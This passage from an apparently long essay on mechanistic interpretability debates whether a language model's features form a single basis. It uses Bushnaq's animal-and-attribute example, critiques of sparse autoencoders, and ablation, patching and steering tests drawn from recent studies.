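The counterexample is a construction, but Bushnaq guesses that cases like it are common, because a large language model seems to consist of many circuits that need not share one set of directions. The full pattern would be two groups of features that each add up to the same part of the activation vector, with circuits in the same layer that read both. No published experiment seems to have found this in a trained model, though several recent studies found parts of it.

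Many variables can be read from overlapping subspaces, and this is the easiest part of the example to find. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that, in three language models doing arithmetic, the subspaces from which probes could read two different concepts usually overlapped more than expected by chance. The paper attributes this partly to related concepts depending on the same digits. But a probe shows only what information can be read from the model's representations, and the model might not use any of it.

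Readings that look different can also be the same. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) studied linear maps that researchers fit to a model's activations to extract facts, such as which country a capital city belongs to. They applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations. The maps for the country of a capital and the country of a food extracted much the same thing, a general "country of" property. Finding many apparently different readings is therefore weak evidence that circuits read many different things. The maps were also fitted by researchers and need not match any circuit in the model.

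*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages form a curve, which can be nearly reconstructed from ten sparse features, with about two active at a time. So the model represents 150 possible counts in six dimensions, much like the 1,000 animals in fifty, and there is more than one good way to describe them.

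Three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in one layer read this subspace. Each compares the current count with the line width, but with a different offset, so each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. The model needs several heads because one alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation vector in the six-dimensional subspace with the part for another count, the model's prediction of where to break the line changed. Neighbouring circuits can therefore read one subspace in different ways. But the study doesn't show that some circuits use the ten sparse features while others use the six coordinates. The features and coordinates are the researchers' alternative descriptions, and the heads all use the count for the same purpose.

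A comparison task gives a closer match. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, for the larger of two numbers. By layer 14, the model stores both numbers at the position of the second one, along two nearly perpendicular directions. Moving the activation vector within the plane of these directions predictably changes the answer, even though the full space has 3,584 dimensions.

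Neurons in layer 14 then read different directions in this plane. Some respond to a range of values of one number, and others to a combination of the two, for example by comparing them within a limited range. The two number directions form a basis of the plane, so a direction for the difference between the numbers would be redundant in a dictionary that has both. But a neuron that compares the numbers has to read a direction that mixes the two. If each neuron counts as a circuit, this is a small example of Bushnaq's pattern.

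It is doubtful that this case should count as a violation of the dictionary assumption. Neurons in a layer almost always have different input directions, so if every neuron's readout were a feature, practically any network would violate the assumption. The animal example is persuasive because "elephant" and "size" are both meaningful variables, while a layer-14 neuron may supply just one piece of a comparison that the next layer completes. Hindupur and colleagues also found some of their directions by a search that can settle on shortcuts. They show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them. They used a single prompt format and mostly two-digit numbers.

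The same model shows how different circuits could use one concept in different ways. Its representations of numbers lie along a curve, but the comparison uses only a single line through them. Hindupur and colleagues think that other tasks, such as addition, may use more of the curve, though they didn't test this. If so, one circuit would read a number from an activation vector as a position on a line, and another would read it from the same vector as a point on a curve.

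Bushnaq has since worked on a method for finding circuits in a network's weights, an approach he had suggested for recovering both the animals and the attributes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They found two parts of one weight matrix in an attention layer that respond to overlapping sets of words. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both help the model connect such a word with a later verb, as in "it is" or "there is", so on the word "it" two neighbouring circuits do similar work through different readouts.

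This fits the idea that circuits need not agree on one set of variables, but two readouts that respond to the same word may come from separate parts of the activation vector. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test whether these two share a subspace. They did measure the overlap between the subspaces that whole attention heads in this layer read when copying information from recent tokens. For most pairs of heads, the overlap was close to, or slightly below, what random matrices would give.

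## Which features are primary and which are derivative

In Bushnaq's example, anyone who knows an animal's fifty attributes can work out which animal it is. Several people who discussed the example with him concluded that the attributes are the model's real units and that "elephant" is only a name for a particular sum of them. On this view the attributes are primary features, which can be defined without other features, and the animals are derivative features, whose values follow from the values of others.

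These definitions don't determine which group is primary, because each can be derived from the other. In the small version with two attributes, a size of 0.8 and a furriness of 0.6 give an elephant value of 1, and an elephant value of 1 gives a size of 0.8 and a furriness of 0.6. The example of a large house is a reason to treat the attributes as primary, since a house has a size although no animal is present. But one would still need to explain why an example about houses should determine the basic units of an elephant.

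### Units that vary freely

David Chanin, lead author of the study on absorption, proposed that the base units are the features that can vary freely. Red and triangle qualify because a model can represent a red circle or a green triangle. "Red triangle" does not, because nothing is left to vary once the colour and shape are fixed. To qualify, "elephant" would need its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the attributes, so that the model could combine it with small, pink or furry. Bushnaq's model has no such direction, so it would produce the same activation vector for an elephant and a rabbit with the same attributes.

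Chanin compared the case to an argument in Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024). Till thinks a true feature should encode one reasonably clear quantity, play a causal role in the model, and be in its "most atomic form". The sum of two true features might meet the first two conditions and still not be atomic.

Till worried that the sparsity penalty rewards such sums. Suppose features A and B occur together on 20% of texts and a rare feature C occurs on 1%, all with the value 1 and with perpendicular directions. An SAE with three latents could give one to each feature, or it could use the third for A + B and ignore C. With the usual training objective, the second option gives the lower loss once the sparsity penalty's weight, λ, exceeds about 0.08. The researcher then has a latent for A + B and no sign that C exists.

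*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reports that SAEs learn combinations of features on artificial data modelled on an example with five colours and three shapes. Each input in the example can be described by two features from a set of 8 colours and shapes, or by one from a set of 15 colour-shape pairs. The same choice arises on a larger scale with animals and their attributes.

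Till proposed adding a penalty on the overlap between dictionary directions. In Bushnaq's example this would favour the attributes, because a 50-dimensional subspace can hold at most fifty mutually perpendicular directions, so a thousand would have to overlap. One reader tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. This mildly supports the idea, but the trial didn't check which directions the model's circuits read.

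The free-variation test may not pick out one set of units as primary. If size and furriness can vary independently over all values, so can their sum and difference. For example, a sum of 3 and a difference of 1 means a size of 2 and a furriness of 1. A comment on the toy-model post made a related point, that a different choice of basis could have generated the same data, so an SAE may have no way to learn the original one. On-or-off features such as red and triangle are less likely to have this problem. If each is either 0 or 1, a sum of 2 forces the difference to be 0, so the sum and difference don't vary freely.

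It is also unclear whether the attributes need to vary freely in the text or only in the activation space. Even if each attribute had only two levels, there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, and the thousand animals use a thousand of them. The activation space has room for every combination, but the attributes hardly vary freely in texts about animals. Chanin acknowledged that this could matter. If pink elephants never appeared in training, a circuit that needed only "elephant" might read "elephant + gray", because no training example would penalize the extra part.

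### Directions that have their own circuits

Bushnaq replied that a similar argument would make the neurons the base units, since "size" is itself a weighted sum of neuron values, just as "elephant" is a weighted sum of attributes. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* notes that the neuron axes are perpendicular, so every activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. But individual axes need not have a stable meaning, and few researchers expect to understand a language model one neuron at a time.

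For Bushnaq, the elephant direction counts as a feature because particular circuits read it, regardless of what it is made of. Most sums of attributes are not features by this standard. For instance, no circuit in the example reads 0.3 times size minus 0.7 times tail length.

Adam Newgas, who sided with Chanin, accepted that the elephant combination is special "in some sense". But he thought the faithful account of a circuit for elephant facts is that it checks for grey, big, mammal and so on, even if the model repeats this clumsy check in many places. The repetition seems to weaken his position. If twenty circuits read the elephant direction, listing fifty weights for each takes 1,000 numbers, while defining "elephant" once takes 50 numbers and twenty references to the definition. Both accounts are accurate, but only the shorter one makes it obvious that the twenty circuits read the same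 direction.

Chanin had also objected that the model couldn't represent a tiny elephant, since being large is part of what "elephant" means there. Bushnaq answered that it can, with some interference. Suppose 50 perpendicular attributes contribute equally to "elephant", so that each has a coefficient of 1/√50, or 0.14. Subtracting one unit of size from an elephant makes the elephant circuit read 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 and the size circuit read 0.14 − 1 = −0.86. A circuit that stores facts about tiny elephants could read the direction "elephant minus size", which gives 1.72 for a tiny elephant and 0.86 for an ordinary one.

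Bushnaq conceded that the model can't combine "elephant" with arbitrary values of all fifty attributes. He pointed out that random directions have a similar limit, because interference allows only about seven (√50) attributes to be active at once in a space of this size.

He also separated "elephant plus tiny" from a new animal that looks like a tiny elephant, which he called an exampledon and which would have its own point in the subspace. Another participant asked whether the difference lies in what the model does afterwards. If exampledons had bright purple spleens and none of the fifty attributes recorded spleen colour, a circuit could still produce "purple" whenever "exampledon" and "spleen" were both present. A list of attribute values would leave this fact out, because it is in a circuit that reads the exampledon direction. This is a better reason to keep the animal features than the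 shorter account of the circuits.

### When the model learns something new

Newgas gave a more awkward example. Suppose one circuit stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice, and reads the sum of grey, big, mammal and other elephant attributes. Fine-tuning the model on which animals are worth a lot of points in Scrabble then adds a Scrabble attribute to the activation space. The old circuit keeps reading the old sum, because the new training data contained nothing about what animals fear. Circuits that form during the fine-tuning read a sum that includes the Scrabble attribute, so either of two directions could now be called the elephant feature.

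According to Newgas, a model with a separate elephant label would be better off. Old and new circuits would both read the label, along with other inputs, and one could identify it as what they share.

The two directions would be hard to tell apart at first. If the new attribute gets the same weight as each old one, 0.14, the cosine similarity between the directions is 0.99. After fifty such additions, the original direction and the latest one would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, barely above the 0.7 cutoff that several studies use to count two directions as the same.

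Bushnaq agreed that a tool should show these two circuits as reading two related features, not one. But he thought that any model could have this problem. Fine-tuning might shift an ordinary elephant direction slightly to reduce interference from newly learned features, and an old circuit could go on reading the earlier direction. The difference between the directions has a meaning in Newgas's case, the Scrabble score, and is closer to noise in the ordinary case, but Bushnaq didn't see why that should matter for a tool precise enough to detect how large the difference is.

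That seems right about tools, but it makes "the elephant feature" less definite than it seemed in the original example. A full list of the model's features would contain a slightly different elephant feature for each group of circuits, and a researcher would have to decide how similar two of them must be to share a name.

### An example with a label for each animal

Bushnaq also changed the example to remove the property that Chanin and Newgas objected to. The thousand animals now lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. In 50 of the dimensions, directions correspond to attributes, as before. In the other 50, each animal has a random component that only identifies the animal, so two animals with identical attributes would have different activation vectors. Bushnaq still expects some circuits to look complicated whichever dictionary a researcher picks.

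Whether he is right depends on what the animal circuits read. Suppose each animal's direction has half of its squared length in the attribute part and half in the random part. A dictionary of 1,000 random components and 50 attributes then adds up to the activation vector without counting anything twice. Its coefficients also equal the values of the animal and attribute features, up to a constant scale. If the animal circuits read only the random components, each has one edge in the causal graph, and the dictionary is good.

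But a circuit that reads an animal's whole direction gets half its readout from the random component and half from the fifty attributes, so it has 51 edges. Such circuits are useful because they reduce interference. With random directions, the typical interference from another animal is 0.10 of the signal if the circuit uses all 100 dimensions, and 0.14 if it uses only the 50 random ones. The new example therefore challenges the dictionary assumption less than the original does, because the sum can be correct, but the causal graph can be almost as tangled.

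### A separate description for each text

Another participant suggested choosing the shortest description for each text separately, using animals and attributes together. An ordinary rabbit is then just "rabbit", and a very cute one is "rabbit" plus a little "cute". Describing the cute rabbit with animals alone would take some "dolphin", because dolphins are cute too, and then corrections from many other animals, while describing it with attributes alone would take all fifty.

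The savings are large if each coefficient takes 7 bits, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-2.

| Features available | Ordinary rabbit | Very cute rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 17 bits | up to about 850 bits |
| 50 attributes | 350 bits | 350 bits |
| All 1,050 | 17 bits | 34 bits |

The participant who proposed this attractive way to describe activation vectors concluded that a network's features *can* form a basis but that nobody should require it. As with the unusually large elephant, though, the description leaves out values that circuits read. In the shortest description of the very cute rabbit, the coefficient of "cute" measures how much cuter this rabbit is than rabbits usually are, which makes "cute" a derivative feature, defined by comparison with an animal.

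### The same example under different standards

Under the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, the animals are the atoms if each text mentions at most one animal. The dictionary then has M = 1,000 directions, with at most K = 1 active per text. The theorem's conditions are easy to meet when K = 1. One condition is that no two directions are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. If the directions were random, the largest overlap among the 499,500 pairs would be about 0.6, which is acceptable with γ at about 0.6. The richness condition requires only that each animal appear in at least one text.

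The theorem's conclusion can be checked by hand here. Any other dictionary that uses one direction per text must have a direction along each of the thousand animal lines, so it must contain the animals. A dictionary with fewer than 1,000 directions must therefore use at least two on some texts. The fifty attributes describe every vector exactly, but up to 50 are active at once, and an efficient rival must use fewer than 2K = 2.

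Making the attributes the atoms instead, with M = 50 and K = 50, would violate the richness condition because the attribute settings vary too little. There are only a thousand animals, and a stronger or weaker mention of an elephant changes the length of the vector but not its direction, so the settings lie on a thousand lines through the origin.

Which features are atoms depends on the texts. If some texts involved size alone, as with houses, and others involved an animal with a little extra of one attribute, all 1,050 directions could be atoms, with K = 2. This would require all 550,725 pairs to occur in enough different proportions, and no combination of four directions to come close to cancelling. Even then, the atomic "size" would be zero on an ordinary elephant, where a size circuit reads a positive number.

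One reason to treat the attributes as primary is that a model can raise the size while keeping the other attributes fixed, but it can't change "elephant" while keeping all of them fixed. Another is that the attributes form the smallest possible dictionary, since spanning a 50-dimensional subspace takes at least 50 directions. The second reason is weak by itself, because every other basis of the subspace also has 50 directions, including bases whose directions nobody can interpret.

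A standard based on use keeps both groups, since each has circuits that read it.

| Standard | Animals | Attributes | Which are primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest active features (Theorem 1) | 1 active on a text | Up to 50 active | Animals |
| Free variation | Can't change while the attributes stay fixed | Can change one at a time | Attributes |
| Smallest dictionary | 1,000 directions | 50 directions | Attributes |
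| Use by circuits | Fact circuits read them | Rule circuits read them | Both |

The model's activations and weights are the same in every row, so measuring them further would not settle which row is correct. Features are primary only relative to a standard, and the choice of standard depends on the purpose. Someone compressing activation vectors has good reason to prefer the animal features. Someone predicting how the model will handle an animal that was not in its training data should prefer the attribute features, and someone explaining individual circuits needs both.

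Human vocabularies have words for both properties and objects. Peng and colleagues mention the Swadesh list of concepts that essentially all languages have words for, which includes red, short and round alongside river, knee and sky. They take this overlap between languages as a sign that efficient descriptions tend towards the same concepts. But the words that apply to a thing don't have to add up to it, so a language can have both "elephant" and "big" without double counting.

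### Between memorized cases and true primitives

A former interpretability researcher has suggested that features lie on a spectrum from memorized inputs, through a division of the inputs into cases, to true computational primitives, and that it is a mistake to expect only one kind. Features are usually defined as the computational primitives of a network's algorithm, like the variables a programmer would recover by decompiling a program. In practice, researchers often use the word more loosely, for a noticeable property of the input whose representation they can change to alter the model's behaviour in a sensible way. In much theoretical work, the features are simply given.

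Suppose a model sorts images of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents whether the object is red and whether it is a cube, and the next layer uses these facts to choose a word. Two features, redness and cubeness, describe the algorithm well, but four features, one for each kind of object, could also describe the layer. If there are only twenty images, twenty features would work too, one for each image, because anyone could check that the description gives the right output every time.

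As an SAE grows, it might learn two dense features, then four sparse ones, then twenty. Details that the two main properties leave out, such as a furry or slightly translucent surface, could move the four objects out of a single plane. A dictionary of two directions would then lose information that a dictionary of four keeps.

An explanation that divides a model's behaviour into cases can fail on inputs outside those cases. The researcher used to think this made SAEs useless whenever they found cases, but later changed position. If a model's internal activity differs between the four kinds of object and is similar within each kind, a person can test its behaviour one kind at a time. Some knowledge may also consist only of cases. A model probably has no general rule for celebrities' birthdays, so one feature per celebrity might be the right level of detail.

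Even in a tiny network, it can be hard to tell when one has reached the primitives. One example is a network that adds numbers as a clock does, starting again at zero after a fixed total. Researchers first showed, by checking every input, that one of its layers multiplies sines and cosines, but not how it does so. Later work proposed that the layer approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives xy. Further work found that it approximates a trigonometric integral. All three accounts described the output correctly, but only the last described how the layer computes it.

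In Bushnaq's example, the animals look like cases and the attributes look like primitives. But the model also stores some facts about particular animals, and for those facts the computation uses the case. A single layer can therefore contain features from several points on the spectrum between cases and primitives.

### Doubts that there is a complete set

All of this assumes that enough features, of whatever kind, would describe the whole network. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, doubted this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thought the evidence for some linear features was good, but the strong hypothesis goes much further. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on linear features, each standing for one concept a person can understand, so a large enough catalogue of features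 would explain the network.

Nobody knows what makes a concept simple, a difficulty that already came up with the pronoun latents. "Dog" could be a basic concept or a compound of the breeds. A larger dictionary may not help, because it could list all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes instead of the six individual colours and shapes. Smith compares this to a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system.

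Some of a network's variables may also correspond to nothing in the text, just as a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count that describes nothing in its input or output. Such variables would be hard to interpret from only the texts on which they are active. Smith saw a related problem in small Pythia models. Several SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a circuit for relative clauses, but the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. If a feature's meaning depends on the circuit that uses it, a single label can be wrong even when the latent is real.

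A network might also contain knowledge that no feature represents. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep shows that it leads to better positions. The program has some variable for its choice, but the reason is spread over the whole search and may not be represented in any one place. Smith doubts that a language model contains a literal search like this, and uses the example only to show that knowledge can take this form.

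This argument is a problem for every standard in the table above, since each one chooses among features that someone has already identified. Smith suggests that circuits may be primary and features sometimes their by-products. An "Arabic" feature, for example, explains little until someone knows what computes it. A circuit that checks only for letters of the Arabic alphabet and one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar could both produce a feature labelled "Arabic". In a later review of the essay, Smith judged it too cautious and said "is wrong" would have made a better title.

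## What shows that a network uses a feature

A standard based on use is easy to apply to Bushnaq's example, which stipulates what the circuits read. For a trained model, researchers need evidence that a feature is causally relevant, meaning that the network's later computation depends on the feature's value.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, some critics of sparse autoencoders and similar methods distinguished features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of one layer's activation vectors. One way to look for them is to find the set of features that describes those vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables the model uses in its computations, and one could look for them by preferring the features that give the simplest causal graph. The critics argued that a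 method that uses only one layer's activations will tend to find features of the activations, and they gave four cases in which these differ from the features of the model.

Activations can contain structure that the network never uses. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes x + 3y, and that y happens to equal x² in all the available data. The activation vectors then lie along a curve, which a method that searches for structure will find. But the network doesn't use the relationship between x and y. Given x = 2 and y = 5, a point off the curve, it still returns x + 3y = 17. A later layer that only rotates the plane would preserve the curve, so finding the curve in several layers wouldn't show that the network uses it either. Real text contains far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use, and many of them remain in its activations.

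A dictionary can also divide a variable in the wrong places. Suppose the activation vectors lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space, and an SAE covers the curve with 500 latents, each active on a short segment. The network's later layers might instead use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely but a few important stretches more finely. Some latents may resemble the network's directions, but most won't, and the activations don't show which stretches matter. The critics found latents that cover a curve like this in SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer. These latents track a token's position in the text.

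In the third case, the sparsest description is not the one the network uses. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE's four latents could represent the four kinds of object, which the critics call the composed set, or blue, red, square and circle, which is the factored set. The SAE learns the composed set because it is sparser. In the critics' other case, with nine features in each group, the reverse happens.

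| Features in each group | Active in each group | Composed set | Factored set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | 1 | 4 latents, L0 = 1 | 4 latents, L0 = 2 |
| 9 and 9 | 3 on average | 81 latents, L0 = 9 | 18 latents, L0 = 6 |

If *a* features are active in one group and *b* in the other, the composed set needs *ab* active latents and the factored set needs *a* + *b*. The composed set is therefore sparser only when (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) < 1, which in practice means one group has a single active feature. This condition does not depend on what later layers compute. A well-tuned SAE would learn the 18 factored features in the second case, but the network might still use the 81 combinations because they suit its later computations.

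The last case concerns neurons that work together. Ten neurons receive a number x, and a weighted sum of their outputs approximates x². A smaller version with three neurons illustrates this. Let the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and let the next layer read them along (1, 2, 2). For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the readouts are 0, 1, 4 and 9. Only the direction (1, 2, 2) affects the readout. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation vector changes two of the neurons but not the readout, because 2 − 2 = 0. The activations alone don't identify the direction that matters, and the direction along which these four activation vectors vary most is about 36 degrees away from it.

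In such a small network, a researcher could just look at the output weights. That is much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each with ten neurons, and writes the results into a space of 10,000 dimensions. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, these subspaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters. A method that splits up the activations would return many directions that cluster around these subspaces. These directions might look meaningful to a researcher reading the texts that activate them, yet interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

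### Replies to the four cases

Several researchers accepted the cases but doubted that they were decisive. One argued that a method could detect the colour and shape structure without information from later layers. The critics agreed, but said that detecting it doesn't show whether the network uses colours and shapes or their combinations.

Another argument is that composed latents do little harm. The effects of "red square" and "red circle" on a later feature should add up to the effect of "red", because every red object in the example is a square or a circle. On this view, a network doesn't compute in human concepts anyway, so researchers need a readable translation and can work out the network's own units afterwards from its later computations.

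The critics answered that the same defence would work for neurons, since one could start from the neuron values and work out the features afterwards. But the purpose of splitting up the activations is to work out the features. The objector thought this was a fair point but still saw a large difference in readability, because it is hard to learn from neuron values alone that a model represents "red" and "square".

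That position is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which concepts a model represents, but less satisfactory for someone tracing circuits. If there were nine shapes, a circuit that reads "red" would have nine edges instead of one, the same problem as in the size circuit with edges from every animal.

A third reply was that a feature's meaning can't be determined from the weights alone. A researcher could understand every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were. So the data matter too, even if they can't show which features the network uses.

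The most practical suggestion was to change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. One critic doubted that this was enough, because researchers rarely know exactly what the output should be after such a change, and a direction that is merely close to the network's own would also pass the test. The critics conceded that their cases were not a decisive argument against studying activations.

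### Six levels of claim

Some of this disagreement arises because people use the word "feature" for claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation vector carries information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation vector |
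| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can recover the feature's value | The decoder leaves less than a stated share of the variance unexplained |
| 3. Identification | A method has found the feature's own direction | The method recovers the directions from activation vectors, up to order, sign and length |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activation vector | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
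| 5. Causal deployment | The model uses the feature in a particular way | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The features explain the computation | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

A claim at one level doesn't always imply the claims below it. For example, a later layer may use a feature (level 5) without recovering its value accurately (level 2).

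Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, show that a feature can be accessible without being useful. They trained networks to classify pictures of clothing, each in one of ten colours, and varied how strongly colour correlated with the type of clothing. Even when the colours were random, and so no help with the task, a linear probe could read them from the activations. A probe on a different quantity, computed from how the network's output responds to small changes, could read the colour only to the extent that it was relevant to the task. The experiment used small image classifiers, but it is clear evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature that a probe can read.

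Level 4 can't settle the question of the animals and the attributes, though it sounds much stronger, because replacing the activation vector with either group's sum changes nothing. Scoring substitution by average performance can also hide errors. Bushnaq suspects that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its outputs much, since the remaining 5% could be enough for many of the most common predictions.

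Evidence from an intervention also has limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model refusing a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say the change has this effect under the conditions they tested. They can't yet say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards.

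### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers use three main interventions to test whether a network uses a feature. In ablation, they remove the feature, usually by setting its value to zero or to its average. In patching, they replace its value on one input with its value on another. In steering, they add a multiple of its direction to the activation vector. They then run the rest of the network and compare the output with the output without the intervention.

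Suppose a network has circuits that read size along (1, 0) and furriness along (0, 1), and no circuit that reads "elephant". Adding the elephant direction, (0.8, 0.6), raises the size readout by 0.8 and the furriness readout by 0.6. The model then generates more text about large, furry things, perhaps including elephants. Ablating the elephant direction on a text about an elephant reduces both readouts to zero, and patching it into another text raises them. All three tests would make it look as if the network used an elephant feature.

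A stronger test also includes changes that should have no effect. Adding (−0.6, 0.8) leaves an elephant readout unchanged, because 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, but it lowers the size readout by 0.6 and raises the furriness readout by 0.8. If a circuit reads "elephant", its output should stay the same.

The table compares a circuit that reads the elephant direction with one that checks the two attributes separately and outputs the smaller of size/0.8 and furriness/0.6.

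| Activation vector | Output of the elephant circuit | Output of the circuit that checks separately |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6), after adding the elephant direction | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 1.4), after also adding (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.25 |

The change (−0.6, 0.8) distinguishes the two circuits, which steering can't do. That change would not distinguish the elephant circuit from one that multiplies size by 0.8 and furriness by 0.6 and adds the results, because those circuits compute the same function. Newgas and Bushnaq disagreed over this kind of choice between descriptions.

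This invariance test also helps with the critics' worry about directions that are close to the right one but not identical to it. Suppose a researcher's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the one a circuit reads. Steering along it produces 95% of the full effect, so a steering test could easily miss the mismatch. A change of the same length at right angles to the researcher's direction would have no effect if the two directions were identical, but here it can shift the circuit's readout by up to 31% of the full effect.

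A circuit with a threshold may not respond to any small change, so the researcher should also check that an equally large change *along* the direction has an effect. In a 50-dimensional subspace there are 49 independent directions at right angles to any given one, so finding no effect from a change along one of them rules out little. Large changes can produce activation vectors that the network would never produce by itself. The effect is best measured at the elephant circuit's output, because other circuits also read size and furriness and may change the network's final output even if the elephant circuit's output stays the same.

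In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can show, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. They similarly recommend testing a role by predicting which later quantities will change and which will stay roughly the same.

Ablation can overstate or understate a feature's importance, because the rest of the network responds to it. Hu and colleagues compare this to research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops the birds singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to it, which suggests that the sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits. In language models, later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input. A network may therefore use a feature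 even if ablating it has only a weak effect.

### Whether features affect one concept at a time

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that track a concept also control that concept alone. They generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and varied how strongly pairs of properties were correlated in the training sentences.

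By the usual measures, the latents separated the concepts well. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe's predictions of a concept kept improving until it could use at least ten latents.

The researchers then steered the model. For each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", they chose the latent that seemed to contribute most to it and set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on all four concepts. Their selectivity score was the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the total size of the changes in the others. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.62, depending on the SAE and the model, so on average the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. Each side effect could still be smaller than the intended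 effect, because the total covers several other concepts. At least one latent scored much higher, at 2.74.

The effect of steering with two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which explained 93% to 100% of the variance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces but don't affect the output independently. This is a reason not to treat perpendicular directions as evidence of separate functions. The effects of "elephant" and "size" overlap because their directions do, but later layers can also mix features whose directions don't overlap. The sentences came from a simple grammar and covered only four concepts, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, not how common it is in ordinary text.

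### Whether a feature has the same effect everywhere

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has the same effect each time the network uses it. They studied Gemma-2-2B with three sparse autoencoder designs, each with about 65,000 latents. They removed one active latent at a time, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed. If a latent always has the same kind of effect, these changes should point in roughly the same direction in every context.

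The study examined two groups of latents. The first helps the model recall which country a city is in. The second is active throughout tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence or translating a word after some examples.

Removing the selected latents in the second group all at once lowered the model's accuracy for all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In one task, the prompt attaches labels to sets of words and the model must give the right label for a new list. Removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

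Yet few of these latents had a consistent effect on the next token. Of the 239 selected, 159 had effects that fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects in a low-dimensional subspace, and three had effects in a single consistent direction. This makes sense because a latent that helps with copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

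The country latents were more orderly, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one consistent direction. Depending on the SAE design, between 14% and 36% of the latents had effects in a low-dimensional space or some similar structure.

Inconsistent effects on the output are weak evidence that a network does not use a feature. A later circuit might read a copying latent in the same way every time and combine it with whichever word the prompt supplies. The latent would then have a consistent effect on that circuit but not on the output, which is what Hoang and colleagues measured. Their results are a stronger objection to steering, since a researcher who adds one fixed direction usually wants the same change in every context.

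### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can also produce an effect that the feature never has in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case that involves patching along a direction with two parts. One part, called disconnected, differs between two inputs, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the other part, called dormant, but it is the same for both inputs.

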